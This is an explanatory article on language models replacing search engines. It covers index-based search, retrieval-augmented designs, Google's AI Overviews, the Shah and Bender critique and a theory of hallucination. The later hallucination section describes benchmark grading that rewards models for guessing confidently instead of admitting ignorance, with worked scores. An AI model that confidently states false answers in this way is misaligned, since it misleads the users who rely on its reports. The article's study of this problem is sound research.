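# Language models as replacements for search engines: false answers, damage to the web, and what to find out before deployment

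## What does it mean for a language model to replace a search engine?

A search engine finds existing pages that match a query and ranks them as links. For about twenty-five years, people usually found information on the web by typing a few words, reading down a list of links, opening a page or two and piecing together the answer. A language model is a program that writes text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have increasingly asked language models their questions instead. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and many smaller companies now offer AI search, meaning any system in which a language model writes an answer to an information query, whether or not it consults the web.

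### How a search engine finds a page

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and copy what they find. From these copies the engine builds an inverted index, which, like the index at the back of a book, lists the pages that contain each word. It also records how often and where the word occurs on each page. When a user types "what are the health benefits and risks of red wine", the engine looks up the words, gathers the pages listed under them and gives each page a score. A classic score multiplies the number of times a word occurs on the page by log(N/n), where N is the number of pages in the index and n is the number that contain the word. If one page in a thousand contains "wine", each occurrence counts for 3 (using base-10 logarithms), while "the", which nearly every page contains, counts for almost nothing.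 Real engines also use many other signals, such as how many other pages link to a page, whether the words are in its title, and what earlier users clicked on.

In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) describe the standard design of a search engine as index, retrieve, then rank, and remark that hardly anyone had seriously rethought it in decades. A well-known weakness is that an inverted index treats words as strings of characters, so a page on Merlot and cardiac disease may never appear for a query about red wine and the heart. Engines compensate with synonyms and, more recently, with vectors. A neural network turns both the query and the page into lists of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Language models were therefore used in search as another way to score pages well before they wrote answers. The user still got a list of links and could see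 whose page each one was.

Direct answers are also older than AI search. Google's Knowledge Panels, the cards of facts on a results page, come from a database of simple triplets (Thomas Edison, invented, the light bulb). Featured snippets are boxes above the links that quote a passage from a single page. As Metzler and colleagues point out, the database holds only a fraction of what is on the web and can return only bare facts, so it can't help with the red wine question, where the evidence is mixed. A snippet can answer that question only if someone has already written the right passage. But a snippet does have an author, and readers can click through to the original page.

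### How a language model writes

A language model is, in the definition that Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, use, a probability distribution over sequences of words. In practice the model takes the text so far and computes, for every word in its vocabulary, the probability that this word comes next. (Strictly the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of all these steps:

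P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

These probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets by training the model. The developer runs enormous amounts of web text through the model and adjusts the parameters, a little at a time, so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. Further training and hidden instructions placed before the user's question make the model behave like a conversation partner.

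The parameters hold a lot of information about wine and medicine, but not as pages. Metzler and colleagues observe that such models learn assertions, such as that the sky is blue, without linking them to the documents that contained them. An index keeps the address of every page it covers, but ordinary training discards the address and with it the information's provenance, meaning where it came from, who wrote it, when and in what context. A model produces hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no basis in its sources, by the same word-by-word process as true statements, and the two look the same on the screen.

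### The proposal to drop the index

Metzler and three co-authors, all at Google Research, wanted to know what would happen if search did without an index. They argued that people with questions would like to ask an expert, but search engines give them a list of documents to read. They called language models "dilettantes" because the models were fluent on every subject but could not cite documents to support what they said. They wanted answers as good as a human expert's, but said the system need not understand the subject to produce them.

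They sketched a "corpus model". An ordinary language model takes in words and puts out words. A corpus model would also have an identifier for every document, and would learn in training which words belong with which documents and which documents belong with each other. Training would replace indexing, and a single run of the model would replace retrieval and ranking. The model could return document identifiers for a query, as a search engine does, or answer a question and cite documents for each assertion, much as a good Wikipedia article does. It could also take a document's identifier and summarise that document or list related ones. For the red wine query, which is their example, they pictured a coherent answer that lays out the evidence for benefits and risks, with references to the sources.

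A disclaimer on the first page describes the paper as a research proposal, not a roadmap for any Google product, and the paper lists many unsolved problems. Models hallucinate, and the group thought developers would have to deal with this before anyone could trust the output as they trust an expert. There was also no settled way to train a model to cite sources. Developers could have the model write first and add references afterwards, but because the two steps are separate, the references might not match the text. Adding new pages was difficult too, because a network that learns new material tends to lose some of the old, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Removing a page is even harder, because privacy law may require every trace of a document to be deleted, and a model's parameters contain no separate entry for an engineer to delete.

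They also worried about scale and control. The web has no upper limit on its number of documents, so the number of document identifiers would keep growing, and so would the model. Models also absorb the biases of their training text. When a word-based engine returns a bad result, its designers can usually see why and write a rule to fix it, but with a neural network it is often unclear what to change. They said that answers should rest on authoritative sources, show where their information comes from, avoid bias, represent several perspectives fairly and use language the reader can follow. They conceded that even defining a way to measure all this was a hard research problem.

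In 2022 Chirag Shah and Emily Bender, both at the University of Washington, objected in principle to the Google group's proposal to give language models this role. Meanwhile, companies mostly kept the index and put a model on top of it, rather than following the group's design.

### One question, three designs

Products that answer questions with a language model differ mainly in what they do before they start answering. This section takes the red wine query through each design, because the designs differ in how much chance they give the user to check the result.

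In an **answer from memory**, the model produces the text from its trained parameters alone, without retrieving any documents. The user sees a few smooth paragraphs, probably something about the heart and something about cancer. The language model output that Metzler and colleagues used for comparison was like this. It was focused and seemed to settle the question, but it gave no sense of how authoritative or complete it was. The answer also has no date, and it will not reflect any change a health agency made to its advice after the training data ended. If the user asks for sources, the model generates them in the same way as the rest of the text. Sadeddine and colleagues note that models sometimes make sources up, so the user has to run a search to check anything.

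In **retrieval-augmented generation**, the system searches for documents before the model writes an answer. It often rewords the query, then finds matching documents through an ordinary index. It adds passages from them to the model's input alongside the question, with an instruction to answer from those passages. The model then writes the answer word by word as before, and the interface shows links beside the sentences or below the answer. For a question about red wine, the user might see a paragraph with links to a hospital's website, a newspaper article and a public health agency.

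This design avoids several of the problems on the Google group's list. A new page can inform answers as soon as the engine has indexed it, and a page removed from the index is no longer retrieved, all without retraining. The user can also check the linked pages, which have authors and dates. An answer is grounded if each of its claims is supported by an identifiable source, and a link beside a sentence does not guarantee that support. The model still writes the words, its parameters still influence them, and it may attribute to a page something that the page does not contain. Sadeddine and colleagues also mention a milder fault, which is that the system may cite a page that merely repeats the original source and so leave whoever did the work unnamed.

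The most elaborate design lets the model **run several searches before it writes**. For the red wine question, the model might first write narrower queries on alcohol and heart disease, alcohol and cancer, and what counts as a moderate amount. The system runs them and returns the results, and the model writes new queries where there are gaps. After some rounds it composes an answer, which can run to several pages with dozens of links. Ryen White of Microsoft Research, quoted in *Answer Engines Redefine Search* in Communications of the ACM, points out that the familiar list of ten links suits the limits of human attention. A model could take in thousands of documents and would not need them ranked.

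Such a system gives the user more links than anyone is likely to check. The user may also be unable to see which queries the model ran or which pages it retrieved and then left out, though these choices shaped the answer. Some products display the searches, but few people will retrace them. Google took the design a step further in May 2026 by announcing "information agents". According to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), a user sets one up on a topic, and it monitors blogs, news sites, social posts and live data around the clock. It sends a written update when something changes, so the user no longer types a query for each answer or picks a result.

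### What people use at the end of 2026

Almost no product has replaced links entirely. The typical results page now has a written answer on top and links underneath, so the extent of replacement depends on how often the answer appears and how much of the page it fills. Google's choices matter most because it has about 90% of the search market. Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave Search also offer written answers, as do browsers such as Opera and Edge.

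Google launched AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries it shows above its links for some queries, in May 2024. The marketing data firm Semrush found them on 6% of queries in January 2025 and on nearly 20% that May, according to Communications of the ACM. Pew Research Center, using people's browsing data, found them on 18% of Google searches in March 2025. By July 2026 the share had risen to about 43% according to the analytics firm Similarweb and about 48% according to Semrush, as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). Those figures are averages over all kinds of query, and queries that seek information get summaries more often. In Pew's data, only 8% of searches of one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of those with ten words or more. Pew also found that the typical summary was 67 words long and that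 88% of summaries cited at least three sources.

AI Mode goes further by replacing the results list with the model's answer, and users can ask follow-up questions. Google first tested it on paying subscribers in March 2025, then opened it to everyone in the United States that May and to more than 40 other countries in October, according to PPC Land's *Google Search gets agents, a new search box and Gemini 3.5* (2026). In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had over 1 billion.

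Someone becomes a monthly user of AI Overviews by searching for anything that triggers one, so the 2.5 billion counts people who come across machine-written answers, whether or not they want them. AI Mode's billion includes people who opened it once in the month, and it looks much smaller when measured by activity. PPC Land's *AI still under 2% but growing* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, AI Mode's share of activity in the research firm Datos's desktop panel was below 0.2% in the United States and 0.25% in Europe, although it grew faster that March than in any month before. The panel leaves out phones, and the figures predate Google's largest change.

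That change came in May 2026, when Google rebuilt its search box and joined the two features. A question now leads to a results page with an AI Overview, and a follow-up question leads into AI Mode, with links at each stage. GBH's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026) describes the redesign as a merger of artificial intelligence with traditional web search. AI Mode did not become the default, but PPC Land's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) quotes a search consultant, Haynes, who thought Google was getting close to that. She also noticed that once she was in AI Mode, she did not need to click on any website.

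*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini chatbot passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. According to figures it cites from the measurement company Comscore, ChatGPT's share of Americans' prompts to seven assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. In the Datos panel, ChatGPT still reached about 35% of desktop users in the United States in March 2026, and about 45% in the EU and Britain.

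None of this has stopped people from using Google so far. Google's search revenue rose 12% in the third quarter of 2026, and Pichai told investors that the number of queries was growing faster than at any time in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). He credits the company's AI investments, though he has an interest in saying so. On nearly half of queries, the first thing people see is an AI-generated paragraph.

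It can be hard to tell which design produced a chatbot's answer. The same text box may return an answer from memory or a retrieval-augmented one, depending on whether the system ran a search. Similarweb figures reported in *Google's AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches* (Drecksler, 2026) suggest how often each happens. By May 2026, after a more than fivefold rise in a year, 6.8% of ChatGPT queries on American desktops produced an answer with citations. Many of the other 93% were requests for code or a letter, which need no source, but the rest were questions whose answers came with no citations to check them against.

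## What is the argument against it?

Chirag Shah, who studies how people look for information, and Emily Bender, a linguist, draw on both fields in their case against AI search. *Situating Search* (2022) responds to Google's vision of a search engine that replies as an expert would. Google had presented that vision the year before in the paper by Metzler's group, a demonstration of a chatbot called LaMDA, and a blog post about a model called MUM. After ChatGPT came out, Shah and Bender returned to the subject in *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), which adds a longer list of harms and warns about synthetic text polluting the web.

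Their technical objection is that a language model is the wrong kind of machine for search. They give more weight to a conceptual objection, that handing people answers would serve them badly even if the answers were right. Bender told MIT Technology Review that she saw "something wrong with the vision", apart from the limits of the technology.

### The argument in steps

Neither paper sets the argument out as premises and a conclusion, so what follows is a reconstruction. The technical objection goes like this:

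1. A language model learns which words tend to occur with which. That is the form of language, and form is all the model has.
2. A learner cannot acquire what its data do not contain, and text on its own does not contain meanings.
3. So the model has no body of facts that it puts into words. When its text is true, the reason is that similar strings in the training data made those words likely.
4. People tend to trust text that sounds like conversation.
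5. Therefore a model's text is not a trustworthy source, and people will trust it anyway.

The conceptual objection starts from people:

6. People search in order to learn, compare and decide, as well as to look up facts.
7. For this they need to see several sources, know where each comes from, and change the question as they go.
8. A single written answer hides the range of sources and makes the matter look closed.
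9. A search system should support learning and comparing, even at some cost in speed and convenience.
10. Therefore a system that writes answers is a poor general replacement for a search engine, however accurate it becomes.

The technical and conceptual objections share no premises, so someone who thinks that models do grasp meaning can reject the technical objection and still have to answer the conceptual one. The claim that search systems should support learning, even when this slows people down, is a value judgement that no experiment will settle. The other premises are claims about machines and people, and most of them can be tested.

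### Form, meaning and reasoning

The claim that text contains no meanings comes from a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, *Climbing towards NLU*, whose best-known passage is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and replies in place of one islander. Its replies seem sensible, but it doesn't know what a coconut is, for example, because nothing in the signals connected the word with the thing. Bender and Koller think a language model is in the same position.

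How much this proves depends on the definition of meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts the proof under some mainstream definitions but not others. If meaning is a relation between words and things outside language, a system whose only access to the world is text cannot have it, however much text it gets. The same paper criticizes researchers for citing the octopus as if it exposed a flaw in particular models that better training could fix. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference, the thing it picks out, and its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, but both refer to Venus. If sense counts as meaning, models arguably have some of it.

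Another reply is that text partly reflects how the world is arranged. A map represents a region because its points are arranged as the towns are, and *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers whether a model's internal states could represent the world in a similar way. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers some evidence. The vectors that models learn for words from text alone line up with the vectors that vision models learn from pictures, closely enough that a researcher can start from a word and retrieve the right visual concept. A text-only model with such vectors would know something about the things its words refer to, though it would never have seen them.

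Shah and Bender extended the argument from meaning to reasoning. Metzler's group had listed arithmetic and reasoning about time among the problems still to solve. Shah and Bender replied that expecting a language model to reason was a category error, and that any right answers were strings the model happened to assemble from its training data. They repeated in 2024 that there was no reason to expect reasoning to emerge from such systems. Guerzhoy (2024) makes clear in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* that the octopus story contains a similar prediction, that complicated enough questions would expose the octopus.

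The claim that models cannot reason is now false. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians have run it through several checkers, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The model can't have assembled it from proofs in its training data, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

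The conclusion about trust holds up better than the premise. Mathematicians could check the proof mechanically, so nobody had to trust Claude on any line of it. No comparable check exists for an answer about eviction or red wine. A model that reasons well may still be a poor source if it has relied on a bad page or the facts have changed since its training. But the octopus argument can no longer support the conclusion, which now has to be based on evidence about how often answers are wrong and whether people notice.

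In *Information literacy and chatbots as search* (2024), Bender wrote that a model's correct answers are correct "just by chance", and that a system that is right 95% of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right 50% of the time, because people will trust it more and be less able to catch the remaining errors. A system that is right 95% of the time isn't right by chance in any ordinary sense. Her comparison of the two systems depends on how many false answers people reject. If they believe everything the better system tells them, they pick up 5 false beliefs from every 100 answers. The worse system gives them 50 false answers, so it does less damage only if they reject more than 45 of these, or 90%. That could happen, since people who find a system wrong half the time may stop believing it altogether, but then they would also lose its 50 correct answers.

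### Why people search

The conceptual objection, which doesn't depend on any of this, starts from the information scientist Gary Marchionini's division of searches into lookup, learning and investigation. "How tall is Mount Fuji?" is a lookup. Google's own example for MUM was a hiker who had climbed Mount Adams and wanted to know what to do differently to prepare for Mount Fuji. That person has to find out about weather, trails and equipment, and may not yet know which of these matter.

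For a finer division, Shah and Bender turn to Nicholas Belkin, whose group in the 1990s described what a searcher is doing along four dimensions. Each has two ends:

| Dimension | One end | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Searching for something one knows exists | Scanning a collection to see what is there |
| Goal | Selecting items that meet some criterion | Learning about a subject or a resource |
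| Mode of retrieval | Specifying an item one can already identify | Recognising a useful item on seeing it |
| Resource | The information itself | Meta-information, such as who published something and what it covers |

The four dimensions are matters of degree, but treating each as a choice between two gives 16 combinations, which Belkin called information-seeking strategies. Someone who wants a particular report and knows its title is searching, selecting and specifying, and wants the information itself, so a short, closely matched set of results is enough. Someone who has just learned that tenants have rights is scanning, learning and recognising, and needs meta-information about who offers help. The results should be varied, with enough description to tell them apart. People also change strategy midway. A person shopping for a mattress may not know at first what mattresses cost or how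 to judge them, but may be ready to filter by price after some browsing.

Shah and Bender object that the Google proposals focus on what the model has stored and largely neglect what the user is doing. They want a search system to support all 16 strategies and the moves between them, though they admit that no existing search engine does. They grant that a conversational agent could work well for direct lookup, and Bender uses a voice assistant to convert units in recipes. But they make an exception for dangerous subjects, where a confident wrong answer with no visible source could do serious harm. They borrow the example of someone who takes OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asks how many drinks are safe that evening.

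The framework is a good guide to what people do, but it can't show by itself that written answers fail. Shah told UW News that the proposed systems would fail in most of the 16 cases. The paper discusses five of them, and its conclusions are predictions that Shah and Bender didn't test on users. Some of the examples are also weak. Metzler and colleagues had said that lists of results suit online shopping, so they could agree with Shah and Bender about mattresses, although they did want one model to handle every kind of search. And a chatbot can now show a table of products, ask about price and narrow the choice, which Shah and Bender expected to be too cumbersome in conversation.

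Smith and Rieh (2019), in *Knowledge-Context in Search Systems*, independently argued that search engines should help users compare and evaluate sources. They were worried about ordinary results pages, which already mixed links with facts lifted out of context. Bender's favourite example is a medical query that returns links to the Mayo Clinic, WebMD, the site of the television doctor Dr. Oz and a patients' forum. In *Information is Relational* (Bender, 2024), she asks readers to suppose that a chatbot reproduces the information from these sites reliably. However accurate the chatbot is, the user still loses the chance to treat Dr. Oz's advice differently from the clinic's, to get to know the sites over time, and to discover a community of people with the same illness.

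### Two queries, three ways of answering

Someone facing eviction might type "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The web has pages from state and local governments, religious and secular non-profits, and companies that prey on people in trouble. This person doesn't yet know what kinds of help exist, so they first need an overview. A list of links gives a rough one and shows the source of each result. A language model's written answer might combine any of these pages and cite one or two. Even if every sentence were true, the reader would not know what the model left out or whether any suggestion came from a predatory company. A librarian could do better than either by asking where the person lives and whether they have received an eviction notice.

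A list of results is weak protection, though. Shah and Bender concede that search engines let sources of misinformation climb the results until they appear next to credible ones. Shah also told UW News that most people don't know how to do their own research and click on whatever confirms their biases. A frightened tenant may well click on the predatory company. Unlike a bare list, a careful written answer could warn against such companies.

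The other query is based on a true story. In March 2020, a friend who needed medical attention but was afraid of catching COVID-19 in an emergency room texted Bender. As she told UW News, Bender searched Google for a 24-hour advice nurse, saw snippets from several websites, and forwarded the University of Washington's number because she trusted the institution. Her friend waited on hold for a long time, then reached a nurse who couldn't help because the friend had the wrong medical plan. In the United States, the line a patient can use depends on their hospital or insurer, and someone who doesn't know this won't name either in the query.

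A librarian who had helped people find an advice nurse line before would ask about insurance first. A list of links displays the organisations' names, so the user has at least a chance of noticing that each line belongs to a particular provider. Shah and Bender expected a language model to produce something that looks like a phone number but may not be a real one, and perhaps to link it to the wrong page. They also explained why it would leave out the condition that only the provider's own patients can call. Pages about advice nurses say that "you" can call at any hour, and only the context shows who "you" are. A model that learned from many such pages would repeat the "you" without that context.

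The story is a good example of text that has lost its context, but it is weaker evidence about language models, because the snippets came from an ordinary search engine and Bender chose among them herself. The paper also says that a machine that could stand in for the librarian would need science-fiction-level advances, but a chatbot can now ask which insurer someone has. Whether it asks before answering depends on how the developer has designed it, and one that answers immediately would fail Bender's friend just as the snippet did.

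### The harms listed in 2024

*Envisioning Information Access Systems* begins its list of harms with ungrounded answers and ends with the labour and energy that go into the models. The four harms in between concern the user's position, and each existed in some form before AI search.

The paper takes its definition of bias, systematic and unfair discrimination, from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. Safiya Noble, an internet studies scholar, had already documented Google searches for "Black girls" that returned pages of links to pornography. Shah and Bender expect language models to make things worse, because readers can see that a prejudice on someone's web page is that person's, but in a model's fluent prose it looks like the finding of an impartial machine. They also worry about questions with prejudice built in. In 2021 Google responded to "What is the ugliest language in India?" with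 a box that named Kannada, which some 40 million people speak. Anyone who answers such a question without disputing it accepts that there is an ugliest language. But that box was a snippet from a web page. Shah and Bender's remedy is to dispute the premise, which a written answer can do and a list of links cannot, so on this point their argument favours the kind of system they oppose.

Without transparency, users can't tell which data went into an answer, what the system passed over, or how confident they should be. Even the controls can mislead them. Microsoft's Bing chatbot once offered "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" settings, which changed how readily the software picked less likely words, but a user might reasonably think that "Precise" guaranteed accuracy. Transparency also matters to people other than the user, since anyone the system makes a false claim about needs a way to get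 it corrected. Search engines don't explain their rankings either, but they show whose page each result is, which can be enough for a user to judge it. In May 2024 an AI Overview reported that Mount Rainier was unlikely to erupt during most people's lifetimes, "with the possible exception of the very end". The line came from a satirical Seattle newspaper, whose readers would have known it was a joke.

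In this account, users lose agency gradually. A person who goes straight to a website has the most control. A search engine reduces that control by choosing and ranking results, but the user can still look further down the list or question a result. With a single response, the user can do little more than reword the prompt to change its length or style. This description fits a chatbot that answers from memory much better than it fits current AI search, which usually displays links. Communications of the ACM gives a more exact description, that these systems still cite sources but users have much less need to visit them. Bender has similarly replied that a summary discourages people from opening the links and may omit something critical without anyone noticing. The claim is then about users' behavior rather than their options, and *Envisioning Information Access Systems* itself calls for user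 studies to find out how often people check.

Friction is the small effort of comparing and checking sources. Designers normally try to remove it, but the critics would like to keep some because it gives people a chance to question what they see and perhaps to realise that they asked the wrong question. The 2024 paper includes how to provide it among its thirteen research questions. The paper also cites evidence that users won't welcome it. In a survey of more than 1,300 crowd workers about Bing searches, 61% couldn't imagine a search engine that gave up speed for quality. Bender has called it "infantilizing" to suppose that people get information by having an expert hand it to them, but making adults work for an answer because the work is good for them seems rather paternalistic too. The case for friction is strongest where a mistake would be serious and the user couldn't easily undo it.

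The critics do not oppose every use. In their 2024 paper, they would accept a use where the form of the language matters more than the content, fluency misleads nobody, someone can filter out bias, and the developer has not exploited workers, taken data or wasted energy. They come closest to approving of help with computer code and of finding a half-remembered film title, because the results are easy to check. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, and an ordinary search will confirm the title.

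### What the other side has to say

Metzler and colleagues justified their proposed system partly by the considerable mental burden that a ranked list puts on users. Shah and Bender replied in 2022 that the group had no evidence that anyone had asked for it, and called it a technologist's dream. Their criticism was fair at the time, but so many people have since chosen to use ChatGPT and Gemini that it's hard to argue that nobody wanted such a system.

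Direct answers may serve people badly even when people want them. Matthias Hagen, a German computer scientist who has studied direct answers with Benno Stein and Martin Potthast, told MIT Technology Review that the answer to most questions is "It depends", and that this is hard to get across to searchers. Stein suggested that systems could give reasons for and against different views, but acknowledged that people who never open the second page of results won't want to read opposing arguments. Shah and Bender argue that the fair range of perspectives Metzler's group had asked for isn't enough, because readers also need to know how much support each view has and from whom. Without that information, a fringe theory gets the same standing as a well-supported one.

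The accessibility case is harder for the critics to answer. Metzler's group wanted medical answers in the plainest possible terms, and translations where the best source is in a language the user can't read. Shah and Bender have the same people in mind when they ask how a conversational answer would affect young children, or people with limited literacy who use voice interfaces. For many of these users, a list of ten links is not much help. The critics' 2024 paper cites a 2016 randomised trial in which 89 adults looked for health information. Asked to find a clinical trial that met certain criteria, 33% of those with low health literacy succeeded with the help of a conversational agent, and none did with an ordinary search engine alone. The agent guided people's searches, so the result supports dialogue more directly than machine-written answers.

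Critics of plain-language answers point out that the more someone needs a text simplified, the less able they are to check the simplification. This objection is true and serious, but we should compare the simplified answer with what that person would otherwise have, and a page they can't read is no easier to check. In *Information Access as a Public Good* (Bender, 2024), Bender prefers libraries, where staff help members of the public find information and make sense of it. She also says American libraries are underfunded, so when many people need an answer, their choice is between a chatbot and a page they don't understand.

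Before *Situating Search* appeared, Omar Khattab, Christopher Potts and Matei Zaharia of Stanford had proposed a compromise that would keep the index and use language models to improve it. In Stanford HAI's *A Moderate Proposal for Radically Better AI-powered Web Search* (2021), they imagine asking a language model when Stanford was founded and getting the answer 1891. The university was founded in 1885 and enrolled its first students in 1891. If the user asks for the source and the model names the university's "About" page, the user has no more reason to trust that answer than the date.

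In their system, ColBERT, a language model computes a vector for each word of each page in advance, taking account of the words around it. When a query arrives, the model does the same for the query's words. The system then finds, for each query word, the closest word on the page, and adds up these best matches:

score(query, page) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector of the i-th query word and pⱼ is the vector of the j-th word on the page. The user gets links to the highest-scoring pages, along with the passages that best support them. Because the index stays, the engine can update a changed page by recomputing its vectors in milliseconds, whereas training GPT-3 had cost more than $10 million by the group's estimate.

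Systems with this design can also write answers. A system has to combine information from three Wikipedia pages to find out which most valuable player of a game umpired by Red Flaherty later entered the Baseball Hall of Fame. The Stanford group's example answer names Sandy Koufax and gives separate links for his election, his award at the 1965 World Series and Flaherty's part in it. On HoVer, a benchmark of problems that need several pages, the group's system Baleen raised accuracy from 15% to 57%, but it was still wrong on more than four in ten.

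Shah and Bender accept a good part of this. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* does not object to models that turn words into vectors, and objects only mildly to models that reword a query to match more documents, because the user still reads the documents. The main disagreement is over text that the model writes. The Koufax answer would not satisfy Bender, because it still gives the user a finished answer. But a reader who doubts that Koufax won the award can settle the matter with one click if the linked page confirms that he did.

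## Why do answers come out ungrounded, even with sources attached?

Sometimes a linked page doesn't support the answer beside it, partly because the model that writes the answer can produce false sentences with or without documents to work from. Errors in answers from memory are simpler to explain, and much of that explanation also applies when a search system adds documents.

### Where false answers from memory come from

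In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season. They also asked three popular models for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each confidently gave a wrong title.

The group, mostly OpenAI researchers, proves that even a model trained only on true statements will make errors. The proof compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that can write statements can also be used to judge them, because it assigns each one a probability, and a high probability can be counted as "valid". If the model's judgments are poor, what it writes must also be unreliable.

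To make this exact, let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| the number of statements in each. The judge takes a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Write err for the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_IIV for the share of test items that the judge gets wrong (IIV stands for "Is-It-Valid"). Then

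err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 appears because mistakes on either half of the test turn into false output. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of the errors and rejects 10% of the valid statements. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so together these errors make up at least 10% of its output. The rejected valid statements are low-probability ones, and they make up 10% of real text. If the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match real frequencies, low-probability statements also make up 10% of its output. At most |V|/|E| of the output can be valid statements of this kind, so nearly all of that 10% is false. The model is therefore wrong about 20% of the time, twice the judge's error rate on the test. The corrections for δ and |V|/|E| are usually small. δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated, and |V|/|E| is tiny when there are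 many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

Birthdays also show which facts models tend to get wrong. Nothing about a person's name or job reveals the date, so a model that never saw it in training can only guess. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in many places. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training text with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher sees 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appeared at all, and the model's errors won't necessarily be on the facts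 that appeared once. The exact theorem lowers this minimum by a correction for sample size, which is about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion.

All this applies to a base model, which has been trained on text but not trained further. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that every language model must hallucinate. For example, a program that answers only what it can with a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The bound allows this because such a program imitates ordinary text poorly, which makes δ large.

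The theory also assumes that the training text is true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, counts as a fact any statement that the source documents might contain. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates whenever it produces something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 paper separates errors from valid statements but still assumes error-free training text, whereas real training text contains many errors, which models repeat. Some mistakes also have nothing to do with missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It receives words in pieces such as "EEP" rather than as letters, and a related model that spelled the word out first got the right number.

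Shah and Bender attribute false answers to models having only the form of language, not its meaning. The cause that Kalai and colleagues describe would affect even a system that understood meaning perfectly, because understanding language doesn't reveal a stranger's birthday. Nor does that cause depend on predicting one word at a time. The practical warning about false answers still holds, because rare facts are the ones a user is least likely to know already. But a person who doesn't know a birthday can say so, and it is harder to explain why models so often fail to do the same.

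### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how the field grades its models. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit at best.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. A random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 365 such questions, a model that guesses can expect one point and a model that admits ignorance gets none, so the guesser ranks higher. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser can expect 1 − 364 = −363 points and ranks far below the model that admits ignorance, which still gets zero.

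The group wants benchmarks to state a confidence threshold t in the question itself and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, for t = 0.75 it is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and for t = 0.9 it is 9. With no penalty, any guess is worth making.

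OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the scoring matters. Its model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Applying the proposed penalties to these figures gives the following scores per 100 questions:

| Points lost per wrong answer | Confidence at which answering breaks even | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
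|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 |

Under ordinary grading, the older model scores two points higher, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. With any of the penalties, it scores far lower than the newer model. Both score below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would do better, which shows how easy it is to get a good score on errors alone. However, nobody had told either model about a penalty.

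This is an argument about incentives, not an experiment that trained the same model under two scoring rules and compared the results. It also places a lot of responsibility on benchmark writers, though developers can choose what to reward in training. Still, the arithmetic is right, and it applies to AI search too. If a search turns up nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing over admitting that the search failed.

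### What can go wrong before the model writes

A retrieval-augmented system has to read the query, choose pages, extract and merge passages, write the answer and attach citations. Several of the best examples of failure are older than AI search, because Google already performed some of these steps to produce its snippets.

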